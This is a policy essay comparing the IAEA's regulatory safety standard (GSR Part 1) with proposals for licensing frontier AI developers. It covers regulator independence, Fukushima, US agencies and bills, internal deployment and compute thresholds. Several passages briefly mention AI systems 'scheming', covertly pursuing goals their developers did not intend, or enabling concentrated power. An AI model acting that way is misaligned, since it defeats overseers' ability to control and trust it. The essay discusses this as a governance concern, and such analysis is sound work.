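# The IAEA's Core Regulatory Functions as a Model for an AI Regulator

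## What the IAEA standard asks of a nuclear regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and publishes safety standards. Its standard General Safety Requirements Part 1 (GSR Part 1) sets out what a country needs to regulate nuclear and radiation safety. It centres on the regulatory body, or regulator, which is a national authority with legal power to authorize nuclear facilities, examine the evidence that they are safe, inspect them and enforce the rules. The regulator also needs effective independence, meaning that it can make safety decisions without undue pressure from government, industry or promoters of the technology.

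People who want governments to control the most capable AI systems often compare AI to nuclear technology. A 2023 OpenAI blog post, for example, took the IAEA as a model for an international authority. Other proposals would give an agency nuclear-style powers, such as licensing and inspection, without citing nuclear regulation. GSR Part 1 is a fair standard for judging both kinds of proposal because it is in effect an internationally agreed description of what a safety regulator should do.

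### The document and its current edition

The current edition of GSR Part 1 is 42 pages long and contains 36 numbered requirements. Requirements 1 to 13 concern the government, which has to adopt a safety policy, pass laws and set up the regulator. Two more deal with international cooperation and sharing experience, and the remaining 21 deal with the regulator's organisation and work.

The IAEA arranges its safety standards in three levels. A single volume of Safety Fundamentals states the principles. Safety Requirements, including GSR Part 1, turn the principles into "shall" statements, and Safety Guides use "should" statements to recommend ways to meet the requirements. The most relevant guide here is *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-13, 2018), which explains how a regulator does the work that GSR Part 1 assigns to it.

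The first edition, the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010), was barely a year old when the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan prompted the agency to review its Safety Requirements. The review found no significant weaknesses and led to only a small set of amendments, which went into Revision 1, the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016). This finding covered only the written requirements. Japanese regulation before the accident had failed badly, as a regulator can even when the standard is sound.

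Revision 1 still appears to be current. GRS, a German technical safety organisation, listed the standards under development in March 2025 in *Safety Standards in development* (2025). The list included new versions of the general requirements on radioactive waste and on emergencies, but no new version of Part 1. A draft licensing guide circulated by the IAEA (2025) in August 2025 was still based on Requirements 23 and 24 of Revision 1.

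A new version of the 2016 standard may come, but it probably won't be radically different. In May 2025 the Commission on Safety Standards, the group of senior national officials that oversees the series, approved a long-term plan under which the IAEA should review all its Safety Requirements to see whether they need revising (IAEA, 2025). The commission expects the overarching requirements to stay "largely stable", partly because states copy them into national law. In December it also agreed to review the standards every five years, according to the Russian regulator Rostechnadzor (2025), and the 2016 standard is already well past that interval.

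### Standards, safeguards and national regulators

The phrase "an IAEA for AI" conflates three jobs that different people do under different legal powers. A single reactor, Unit 5 of the Chashma nuclear power plant in Pakistan, is enough to show how they differ.

The IAEA (2026) listed its annual nuclear safety review and a safeguards agreement with Pakistan for the Chashma 5 reactor as separate items on the expected agenda for its Board of Governors' March 2026 meeting. Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors visit a site, compare the uranium and plutonium they find with what the state has declared, and look for undeclared material or equipment. They do not assess whether a reactor's cooling pumps would work in an accident. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states that joined without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Pakistan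 never joined, so it negotiates agreements for particular facilities.

IAEA staff and consultants draft the safety standards, committees of national experts review them, member states comment, and the Commission on Safety Standards endorses the final text. The IAEA does not send inspectors to enforce the standards.

Under Pakistani law, permission to build and run Chashma 5 comes from the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority, not from either branch of the IAEA. Other countries also rely on their own regulators. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote Part 53, a licensing rule meant to suit molten-salt and gas-cooled reactors as well as conventional ones. The rule came out in March 2026, and Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that it had been described as the first new reactor licensing framework since 1989.

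AI proposals borrow from different sides of this division. A plan for international inspectors who verify what countries are building draws on safeguards. If a plan instead calls for an agency to license frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, it resembles national nuclear regulation, even where its backers invoke the IAEA by name. GSR Part 1 is therefore the right comparison for the licensing agency but is of little use for planning the inspections.

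### How far the standard binds anyone

Regulating safety is a national responsibility, and GSR Part 1 does not generally bind member states. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, makes the safety standards binding on the agency in its own operations and on states in operations that the agency assists. The IAEA can also apply them to a state's other nuclear activities at that state's request. Although each requirement is worded with "shall", a government may adopt, adapt or decline it for a national programme that the IAEA does not assist.

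In 2024 a team that included ten senior regulators from ten countries reviewed the IAEA's own internal regulator, the official who oversees radiation safety at its laboratories. World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024) that the team judged the programme well established. The team also recommended that the agency review whether this regulator had enough staff and money and consider formal arrangements to protect the post's independence. The IAEA therefore had gaps to close on resources and independence, both of which its standard covers.

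Most states nevertheless use the standards as a benchmark when they write or change their own rules, according to the Spanish regulator CSN (2026). Several treaties contain similar requirements and do bind the states that join them. The main one for power plants is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which had 98 parties in April 2026. Each party reports on its own performance and answers questions from the others.

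Participation in that exchange is uneven. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records that thirteen parties submitted no national report for the 2026 review meeting, another eleven submitted theirs late, and eleven did not attend. Still, the parties put 5,481 written questions to one another, and only 79 went unanswered. The treaty seems to produce real scrutiny among governments that take part, but has little influence over those that don't.

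A state can ask the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service to compare its laws and regulator with the safety standards. The IAEA calls GSR Part 1 the "backbone" of the review. The government makes a formal request, usually two or three years ahead, and its officials then spend several months, often more than nine, assessing their own system. A visiting team, typically of 12 to 21 people, reads the results, interviews staff and accompanies them to regulated sites over 9 to 15 days. The team makes recommendations where the country falls short of a requirement and suggestions where it could better follow a guide. A follow-up visit two to four years later checks progress. The IAEA encourages the country to publish the report but does not require it to.

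The service carried out 149 missions from 2006 to 2024. The IAEA may suggest that a state request one, but it cannot impose one. Under the EU's nuclear safety directive, however, member states must complete a peer review every ten years, as NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* explains, and the IAEA's service has become their preferred way to comply. An AI standard modeled on the IAEA's would likewise need national or regional legislation to make it binding.

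The reviews identify serious issues. According to the IAEA's analysis, recommendations from recent missions concern regulators' independence, capacity and competence, and the state of their regulations and licensing processes.

### One reactor through the regulatory cycle

GSR Part 1 describes regulation more as a cycle than as a single decision. Chashma 5 can again serve as an example, though the faults described below are invented.

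A regulator needs criteria before it can judge an application fairly. Regulations state what a plant must achieve, and guides explain how the regulator expects an operator to show that the plant achieves it. For example, a regulation might require that a reactor can cool its fuel after losing its outside electricity supply. In some countries a ministry or parliament, rather than the regulator, issues the regulations.

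The applicant then has to demonstrate safety. For Chashma 5, that means submitting analyses of the site, the design and how an accident could unfold, including evidence that the backup diesel generators would start in time. The regulator examines this material itself, a step the IAEA calls review and assessment. If the regulator is satisfied, it grants an authorization, which is written permission such as a licence, usually with conditions. The IAEA calls the holder the authorized party.

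A regulator authorizes a complex facility such as a power reactor in stages, which cover site evaluation, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. Each stage may contain hold points, where work stops until the regulator has received further information and given separate permission. Loading the first fuel is a natural hold point, at which a regulator that approved construction can still refuse to let the reactor start.

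Once the plant is running, inspectors check that the operator follows the rules and the terms of its licence. If they find, for example, that staff have skipped several tests of the diesel generators, the regulator takes enforcement action. It records the breach and requires the operator to correct it. If the breach is serious or persists, the regulator can take stronger measures, up to revoking the licence.

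The regulator completes the cycle by applying inspection findings to the earlier steps. If inspectors find skipped tests, the reviewers may have reason to reopen the operator's safety analysis, and the regulator may add a licence condition on testing. If the same problem appears at other plants, the regulation itself may need changing. The review also guides inspections, since its weak points show inspectors where to look. The IAEA treats these links as part of the regulator's work, so a regulator that files inspection reports but never amends a licence or a rule is leaving part of that work undone.

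Accounts of nuclear regulation usually name four functions: authorization, review and assessment, inspection and enforcement. GSG-13 has seven. The additional ones are making or providing regulations and guides, preparing for and responding to emergencies, and communicating with the public and other interested parties. (The IAEA's peer review service counts five "core regulatory processes", the usual four plus regulations and guides, and handles emergencies in a separate module.)

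The extra functions matter to anyone copying the model. An agency with licensing powers but no written criteria would have to improvise its grounds for refusing an application, and the applicant could fairly call the decision arbitrary. Emergency work covers the operator's arrangements on site and coordination with responders outside it. In most states the regulator also takes part in the response itself, though national practice varies. Under the communication function, the regulator is supposed to seek the public's views as well as inform it. GSG-13 also includes functions that support all seven but seldom feature in political announcements, among them legal help, research, contracts with outside experts, and finance.

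### How strict to be, and who answers for safety

GSR Part 1 requires a graded approach, which matches the strictness of regulation to the size of the risk, because no regulator could give every X-ray machine the attention it gives a reactor. The approach applies to every core function, including how detailed the rules are, how often the regulator inspects, and how severely it responds to a breach. The IAEA contrasts a nuclear power plant with a medical X-ray unit. The regulator reviews and assesses both, but examines the plant in much more depth.

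The IAEA measures risk mainly by what it calls "possible radiation risks", meaning the worst radiological consequences that a release could have if none of the safety systems or protective measures worked. A strong containment building therefore doesn't put Chashma 5 in a category with lighter scrutiny. The regulator takes the containment into account later, when the operator argues that the plant is safe enough to license. Very unlikely events still count if their consequences could be high. On the same logic, a regulator would sort AI models by the harm they could do without their safeguards, and a developer could not avoid close review by pointing to its filters. That harm would be hard to estimate because AI has no equivalent of a reactor's known inventory of radioactive material.

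In setting the grade, the regulator should also consider the maturity of the design, the complexity of the facility, and the expertise of the authorized party. A familiar design with years of operating data may need less attention than a new one. The regulator can revise the grade as its understanding improves, and a run of poor inspection results is a reason to inspect more often.

The operator remains responsible for safety despite all this scrutiny. Under Requirement 5, the government must expressly assign prime responsibility for safety to the person or organization responsible for the facility or activity, and must give the regulator authority to demand compliance and proof of it. Under Requirement 6, complying with the regulator's rules does not relieve the operator of that responsibility. If Chashma 5 passed every inspection and then had an accident, its operator could not defend itself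 by saying that the regulator had approved everything. The rule also explains why the applicant has to prove that its plans are safe. The regulator tests the applicant's argument, and if it had written that argument, it would be checking its own work.

In April 2026 the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety applied this principle to the use of AI in activities related to nuclear safety. They agreed that prime responsibility must remain with the operating organizations and that checking AI tools requires human oversight and competence. They took no position on how governments should regulate the companies that make AI.

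GSR Part 1 covers facilities and activities for peaceful purposes, and paragraph 1.9 excludes military ones unless the state decides otherwise. Civilian and military nuclear facilities are often physically separate, as a power station is from a weapons plant or a naval reactor. But the same general-purpose AI model can serve both a hospital and an army, so a government that copied the exclusion would have to decide whether it applies to a model, a customer or a particular use.

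## Where an AI regulator would sit and how it would be independent

A government that wants to regulate frontier developers must first choose between an international body and a national regulator. A national regulator needs a place in the government and some protection from ministers, the companies and anyone whose job is to help the industry grow.

### A national or an international regulator

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than a human-level general system. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed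 a system and how it secured it. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt the scheme. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

The post cites the IAEA, but the regulator it proposes would need more power than the IAEA has. Each of the four core functions depends on a legal power over the operator. Authorization is effective only if it is illegal to run the plant without it. Reviewers need the power to demand the operator's data, inspectors need a right of entry, and enforcement needs penalties or shutdown orders. National law provides all of these powers. The IAEA reviews safety only by invitation. It does have rights of access for safeguards, but its main sanctions there are diplomatic. Its Board of Governors can call on a state to comply, withdraw the agency's assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council.

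An international authority that could halt a deployment would therefore need a treaty giving it powers that governments have never given the IAEA. The intermediate step in OpenAI's plan, in which individual countries adopt the scheme, is much closer to how nuclear safety works.

Seokki Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024) draws on the IAEA's safety regulation rather than its weapons inspections. Cha argues for shared safety norms that would narrow the differences between national rules and be updated regularly as the technology changes. Cha accepts that nuclear cases do not transfer directly. One of Cha's main concerns is that an AI system could set itself intermediate goals that conflict with what people want, a problem reactors do not present. The shared norms would resemble the IAEA's safety standards and, like them, would depend on national law.

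The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, doubts that anyone could govern AI globally. In July 2026 he told RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He considers the field too complex for anyone to group Russia, China and the United States together and pretend to be managing it. The article's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), presents him as an opponent of global control, but he also called for a practical approach based on common criteria, which is fairly close to Cha's position.

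Grossi wanted to work with the leading AI companies to secure minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The comparison leaves out Rostechnadzor, which regulates Rosatom's civilian plants. In a country without a national AI regulator, an agency that dealt directly with AI companies would rely on the companies' goodwill.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres earlier proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalled, but has since turned to a looser arrangement. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, he called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres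 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted member states to develop the framework within a year and put independent oversight in place. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which nuclear regulators already practise. None of these measures would give a regulator the power to license models.

The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Nuclear energy is an awkward example because international liability treaties make the plant's operator responsible for an accident and largely shield the company that built the reactor. The company that makes an AI model often runs it too, but a hospital or bank may run a model that someone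 else made.

In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson (2023) defended nuclear governance as a guide for AI while conceding much of the case against it. The UN's first attempt, an Atomic Energy Commission created in 1946, failed when the Soviet Union blocked the American plan for controls. The IAEA followed only in 1957, and Backovsky and Bryson agreed that AI could not wait that long. They also accepted that the paths to disaster are clearer for nuclear technology and that digital systems spread more easily. But they argued that the IAEA and the non-proliferation regime are still among the most successful cases of international governance of an emerging technology. That is a fair point about safeguards, but it doesn't show that an international body could license anyone.

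Backovsky and Bryson's account of the Global Partnership on AI is more discouraging. France and Canada led its creation, and by 2023 it had 29 members. Its terms of reference ruled out developing "high-level AI norms or policy", at the insistence of the first Trump administration. According to Backovsky and Bryson, the steering committee read this so broadly that the partnership's experts, including Bryson, could not study AI governance at all. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate, and the partnership illustrates the danger.

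The case for a narrower international body is stronger. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, described one whose inspectors would have access to the supply chain for computing power, know where the largest data centres were and be able to visit them. This is safeguards work, and it also covers a danger that a national regulator is badly placed to handle. A nation could itself instruct an advanced AI system to develop new biological weapons, as Wasil pointed out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), and few regulators could stop their own government from doing that.

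Licensing seems to belong at the national level, but national licensing suits AI less well than it suits reactors. A reactor stays in the country whose regulator licensed it, while people in Barbados use models that companies trained and run elsewhere. At the November summit, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for frontier models. She said yes, and wanted the power to stop using a model to be a condition of the sale. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested making market access depend on accepting common principles. Either measure would give a government some control over use inside its borders, but neither would let it examine a model during training in California. Most countries would therefore depend heavily on the quality of a few foreign regulators.

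### What the standard means by independence

Requirement 3 of GSR Part 1 obliges a government to set up a regulator by law and give it the authority, competence and resources to do its job. Requirement 4 obliges the government to keep the regulator effectively independent, with "functional separation" from bodies whose duties or interests could unduly influence it. Requirement 17 obliges the regulator itself to work in a way that does not compromise its independence. For example, it must keep its distance from promoters of the technology and take special care when it recruits from the industry. It must also intervene when a facility presents significant radiation risks, whatever the cost to the operator.

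This doesn't require the regulator to sit outside the government, and the standard acknowledges that it will never be wholly separate. Paragraph 2.8 sets six conditions instead, which can serve as tests for any proposed agency:

- **Authority and staff.** It has sufficient legal authority and enough competent people.
- **Money.** It has the funds to do its work properly and on time.
- **Own judgement.** It makes its own regulatory decisions throughout a facility's life, including during accidents.
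- **Freedom from pressure.** Politics, economic conditions, government departments and authorized parties do not push its decisions.
- **Access to government.** It can give independent advice on safety up to the highest level.
- **Foreign contact.** It can deal directly with regulators abroad and with international organisations.

None of the conditions comes with a number, so a government can easily claim to meet them. Japan did.

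### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before the 2011 accident, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between NISA and the rest of the ministry. NISA staff had helped draft the 2010 edition of GSR Part 1, so the agency knew the rule on independence. A 2007 IAEA peer review didn't help much either. It judged NISA effectively independent of the energy agency that housed it, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

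Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its 2012 report called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, yet the regulators did not make TEPCO fix the problem. In the 1990s, when another body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout, it asked the operators to write the justification for not requiring this.

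NISA also had the foreign contacts that the standard calls for, but it lacked the independence to act on what it learned from them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA learned of the measures but never passed them on to TEPCO. The inquiry concluded that the measures might have prevented the accident.

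In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts its staff from returning to bodies that promote nuclear power. The authority is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its willingness to deny a power company the use of a reactor is better evidence of its independence than its place in government. In November 2024 it refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because an active fault might run beneath the reactor, which was the first to fail the post-Fukushima safety review.

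### The American regulator under pressure

People who propose an AI agency like the NRC usually mean the NRC as Congress designed it. The president nominates five commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. They serve staggered five-year terms. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It requires the NRC to make final decisions on new reactors within 18 months and to revise its regulations wholesale. It also calls for the NRC to cut staff and reconsider its radiation limits. The order includes a national goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

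There is a reasonable case for much of this. The order points out that only two reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Slow licensing also does harm, including pollution from fossil fuel plants that run instead. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already told the NRC to become more efficient, and an elected government is entitled to set energy policy. A regulator can work to a deadline and still judge independently, as long as it can refuse an application when time runs out.

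The capacity goal and the rewriting of the rules are harder to reconcile with the standard. Setting a target for building reactors is the job of whoever promotes them. If the White House ties that target to the regulator's rules while cutting its staff, it puts pressure on the regulator's judgement and makes it harder for the regulator to carry out reviews. The order may still produce better regulations, but the NRC would have written them under instructions from a government that wants more reactors.

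Three weeks later, on June 13, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause. Hanson said the dismissal was illegal. The White House replied that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals, and that the president may remove people who exercise executive power. Supporters of that view add that if no elected leader can dismiss an official, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for what that official does. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favours nuclear power, objected that arbitrary removals would make regulation less predictable and could delay new reactors.

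The White House has a serious constitutional argument, but its position conflicts with paragraph 2.8 even if the courts accept that argument. A commissioner who has seen a colleague dismissed for no stated reason has reason to hesitate before refusing a licence the president wants.

### An independent commission or the Commerce Department

In June 2026 Rep. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, called for an independent AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Altman had already suggested an NRC for AI.

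Such an agency would do well on several of the tests, judging by the NRC's design. Commissioners with their own statutory powers can decide cases without a cabinet secretary's approval, advise Congress and the president, and work directly with regulators abroad. The NRC also recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. An AI agency could do the same, though it would then depend on a handful of frontier developers for its funding. Fees wouldn't free it from politics, because Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend.

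The NRC's structure is weakest at protecting the regulator from pressure. Hanson's dismissal showed that a rule against removal without cause may not protect anyone in practice. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member, concerns how far Congress can impose such a rule. A bill that copied the NRC's structure word for word would not settle that question.

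The main proposals in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These are the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. Some of the powers in these bills resemble those of nuclear regulators, but the placement is closer to Japan's arrangement before 2012 than to the NRC's. This is because the department has a statutory duty to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. In July 2025 Trump also ordered it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI.

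The office's independence also depends on who appoints its head. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would put an Under Secretary in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this person with no confirmation required, although the president appoints all the department's other Under Secretaries and the Senate confirms them. This exception probably comes from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which gave similar duties to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's existing AI testing body. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Secretary would appoint the director too. An official who owes the job to the Secretary is poorly placed to overrule the Secretary or to bypass the Secretary and warn the president.

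Commerce does have one advantage. CAISI has tested frontier models and worked with its British counterpart, so the department already has some relevant staff and foreign contacts. A new commission would have to build both while the technology moved on. But the FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't mention CAISI, so the new office the bill would create might not inherit those staff and contacts.

CAISI may also have too little capacity at present. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to assess models before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI could carry out the assessments, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The paper adds that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment might be faster and more independent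 than building a private industry of assessors. Any AI regulator would therefore urgently need adequate staff and money, wherever Congress puts it.

In 2026 the Commerce Department, lacking a proper framework, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a reported vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research institute, took no firm position on whether the decision was wise, but it criticized the government for relying on improvised and possibly questionable legal authority and for giving the company no due process. A statute could fix these problems within Commerce by setting criteria and an appeals procedure. It could also give the head of the office a fixed term and no role in export promotion. Paragraph 2.8 would permit such an office in principle, but the bills would have to create that separation, which conflicts with the department's own mission.

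### What the ATOMIC Act takes from nuclear law

Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, sponsored the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act. Despite its name, the bill borrows very little from nuclear safety regulation. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), it would have Energy Department laboratories test advanced models for nuclear security risks before public release. It would apply to developers that have invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used very large amounts of computing power.

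The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" covers help with unlawfully building or obtaining a nuclear weapon, loss of control over nuclear weapons or facilities, interference by terrorists or foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior" by an AI system in relation to weapons or stockpiles. It also covers the generation of "restricted data", a category from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that includes information about the design of nuclear weapons. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out from public sources. The concept is useful for AI because a model could produce restricted data without access to any classified document.

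The bill takes a secrecy rule from nuclear law but not the licensing system. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, described the testing as research and said, "That's not putting guardrails on it." He said lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. The Energy Department is a sensible place for the tests, since few people outside its laboratories could tell whether a model's weapons advice was correct. But it would be a poor place for a general AI regulator because it develops AI for its own scientific and weapons work.

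### Promoting and controlling at once

The IAEA itself combines promotion with control. Its Statute requires it to encourage and assist the development of atomic energy and to prevent misuse of the help it gives. Koenick's (2011) lecture on GSR Part 1, *IAEA Requirements for Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, opens with the passage on development. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) examined what AI governance could learn from this double mission.

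The IAEA's promotional work gives countries a reason to join. A state with no reactors gets little from inspections, but it may want help with cancer treatment or crop research. Guterres offers a similar bargain by pairing common safety rules with a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. A framework that offered poorer countries only restrictions would probably attract few of them.

Helping countries use a technology risks spreading its dangers. Law and Ho cite two studies of this risk. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for some of the IAEA's own technical cooperation. Countries that already wanted a bomb had reason to seek such help, so the link may not be wholly causal. Still,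 an AI body that provided computing power and model access would need to track where they went.

The IAEA can manage this tension partly because it doesn't license reactors. National regulators do, and GSR Part 1 forbids giving them duties that conflict with safety. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics came to see the commission as too close to the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it, giving regulation to the new NRC and most of its other work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

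## Licensing AI developers and reviewing their safety evidence

An independent regulator still has to decide who needs its permission, at what stage and on what evidence. GSR Part 1 covers these decisions in Requirements 23 to 26.

### The rules on authorization and review

Requirement 23 makes authorization a precondition for any facility or activity that is neither explicitly exempt nor approved through notification. Exemption suits trivial risks, such as the radioactive americium in a household smoke detector. Under notification, the operator tells the regulator what it is doing and needs no licence. A reactor needs authorization, so it cannot operate if the regulator never answers the application.

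Under Requirement 24, the applicant must submit an adequate demonstration of safety. Under Requirement 25, the regulator reviews that demonstration, along with information from the vendor, the regulator's own work and any other source, before authorization and again during the facility's life. Reviewers have to understand the design and the safety ideas behind it, not just check that the paperwork is complete. Requirement 26 applies the graded approach to this review.

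Under the supporting paragraphs, the regulator must review any proposed modification that might significantly affect safety, as well as set hold points. It must record the basis for each decision and give the applicant its reasons, and the law must allow appeals. Anthropic had no access to such a process when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable.

### What a licence would cover

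A reactor licence names an operator and a site. AI has no such obvious unit to license, because a developer trains a model, lets its own staff use it, releases it and then keeps changing it. A government could require permission at any of these stages, or license the company as a whole.

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Like nuclear licensing, the act would require a company to get permission first, here before releasing an AI model. Release is the easiest stage to police because a company can hardly sell a model to the public in secret.

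But a developer may use a model before releasing it. On July 15, 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it called Model 2, which only the company was using, so a release licence would not have applied to it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment, meaning that only the developer can use the system. They worry most about a company unknowingly assigning its AI research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They also fear that a company could gain enormous power through internal deployment before anyone outside noticed.

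Stix and colleagues looked at how seven other industries control products before sale, including research and development for nuclear reactors. They sensibly gave more attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which are closer to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. Research reactors are also a useful precedent. A university in the United States needs an NRC licence to run one, even though it sells no electricity. The Atomic Energy Act limits the NRC's regulation of these reactors to what safety and security require, so that research can continue. A similar AI law would put developers' internal use of AI under a lighter licence instead of exempting it.

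*AI Behind Closed Doors* does not recommend licensing. It recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit who has access, set up oversight bodies and share information with government agencies. But it also reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and finds that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release. A legislature could therefore bring internal use under a licensing law largely through the law's definitions.

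*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing process that begins before training. The process is modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types, but it also looks a lot like staged reactor licensing. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization. The application would describe the model, give a timeline and estimate how the model's capabilities would grow. The regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. During monitored training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would have to pass those experiments to receive a "deployment card" stating how it could legally deploy the model.

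The scheme has the advantage that the two sides agree on the tests before either knows the results. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company might use the model internally without permission, and that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is less specific about what would need a license. It considers licensing the deployment of frontier models and "potentially" their development, and compares this with licensing in industries such as aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, without singling out nuclear regulation as a model. It treats licensing as one option among several, alongside a supervisory authority that could punish violations afterwards.

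The remaining option is to license the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports the reasoning behind this. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessing a single model when it goes on sale. Many of the relevant safeguards, such as security against theft and monitoring of internal use, belong to the company and protect several models. Nuclear regulators assess both the operator and the plant. The NRC, for example, examines an applicant's technical and financial qualifications as well as its reactor. The closest AI equivalent would be a company licence with hold points before a major training run, before the model starts doing AI research inside the company, and before release.

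Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed some parts of such a system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His outline has five branches, as Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, and Anthropic has adopted some of them voluntarily. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing. Amodei would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait resembles a hold point on internal use, but it ends on a set date, while a hold point ends when the regulator is satisfied. For the wait to work like a hold point, the regulator would need the power to refuse permission at the end of it.

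### What would trigger a licence

Both early designs use computing power to decide which models to regulate. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, so a regulator can apply this test in advance. Anderljung and colleagues meant the test only as a first filter. They wanted to regulate models that could have severely dangerous capabilities, and warned that better data and algorithms could produce such a model with less computing power.

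The usual threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it for reporting, and California's SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model. When *Certified Safe* came out in 2024, no existing model had reached the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold would have been too high for a licensing law to cover those models.

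Lowering the threshold once would not help for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The regulator would have to cut its threshold to a sixth every year to keep covering the same capability. Each cut would also bring in more developers, whose models might be harmless by then.

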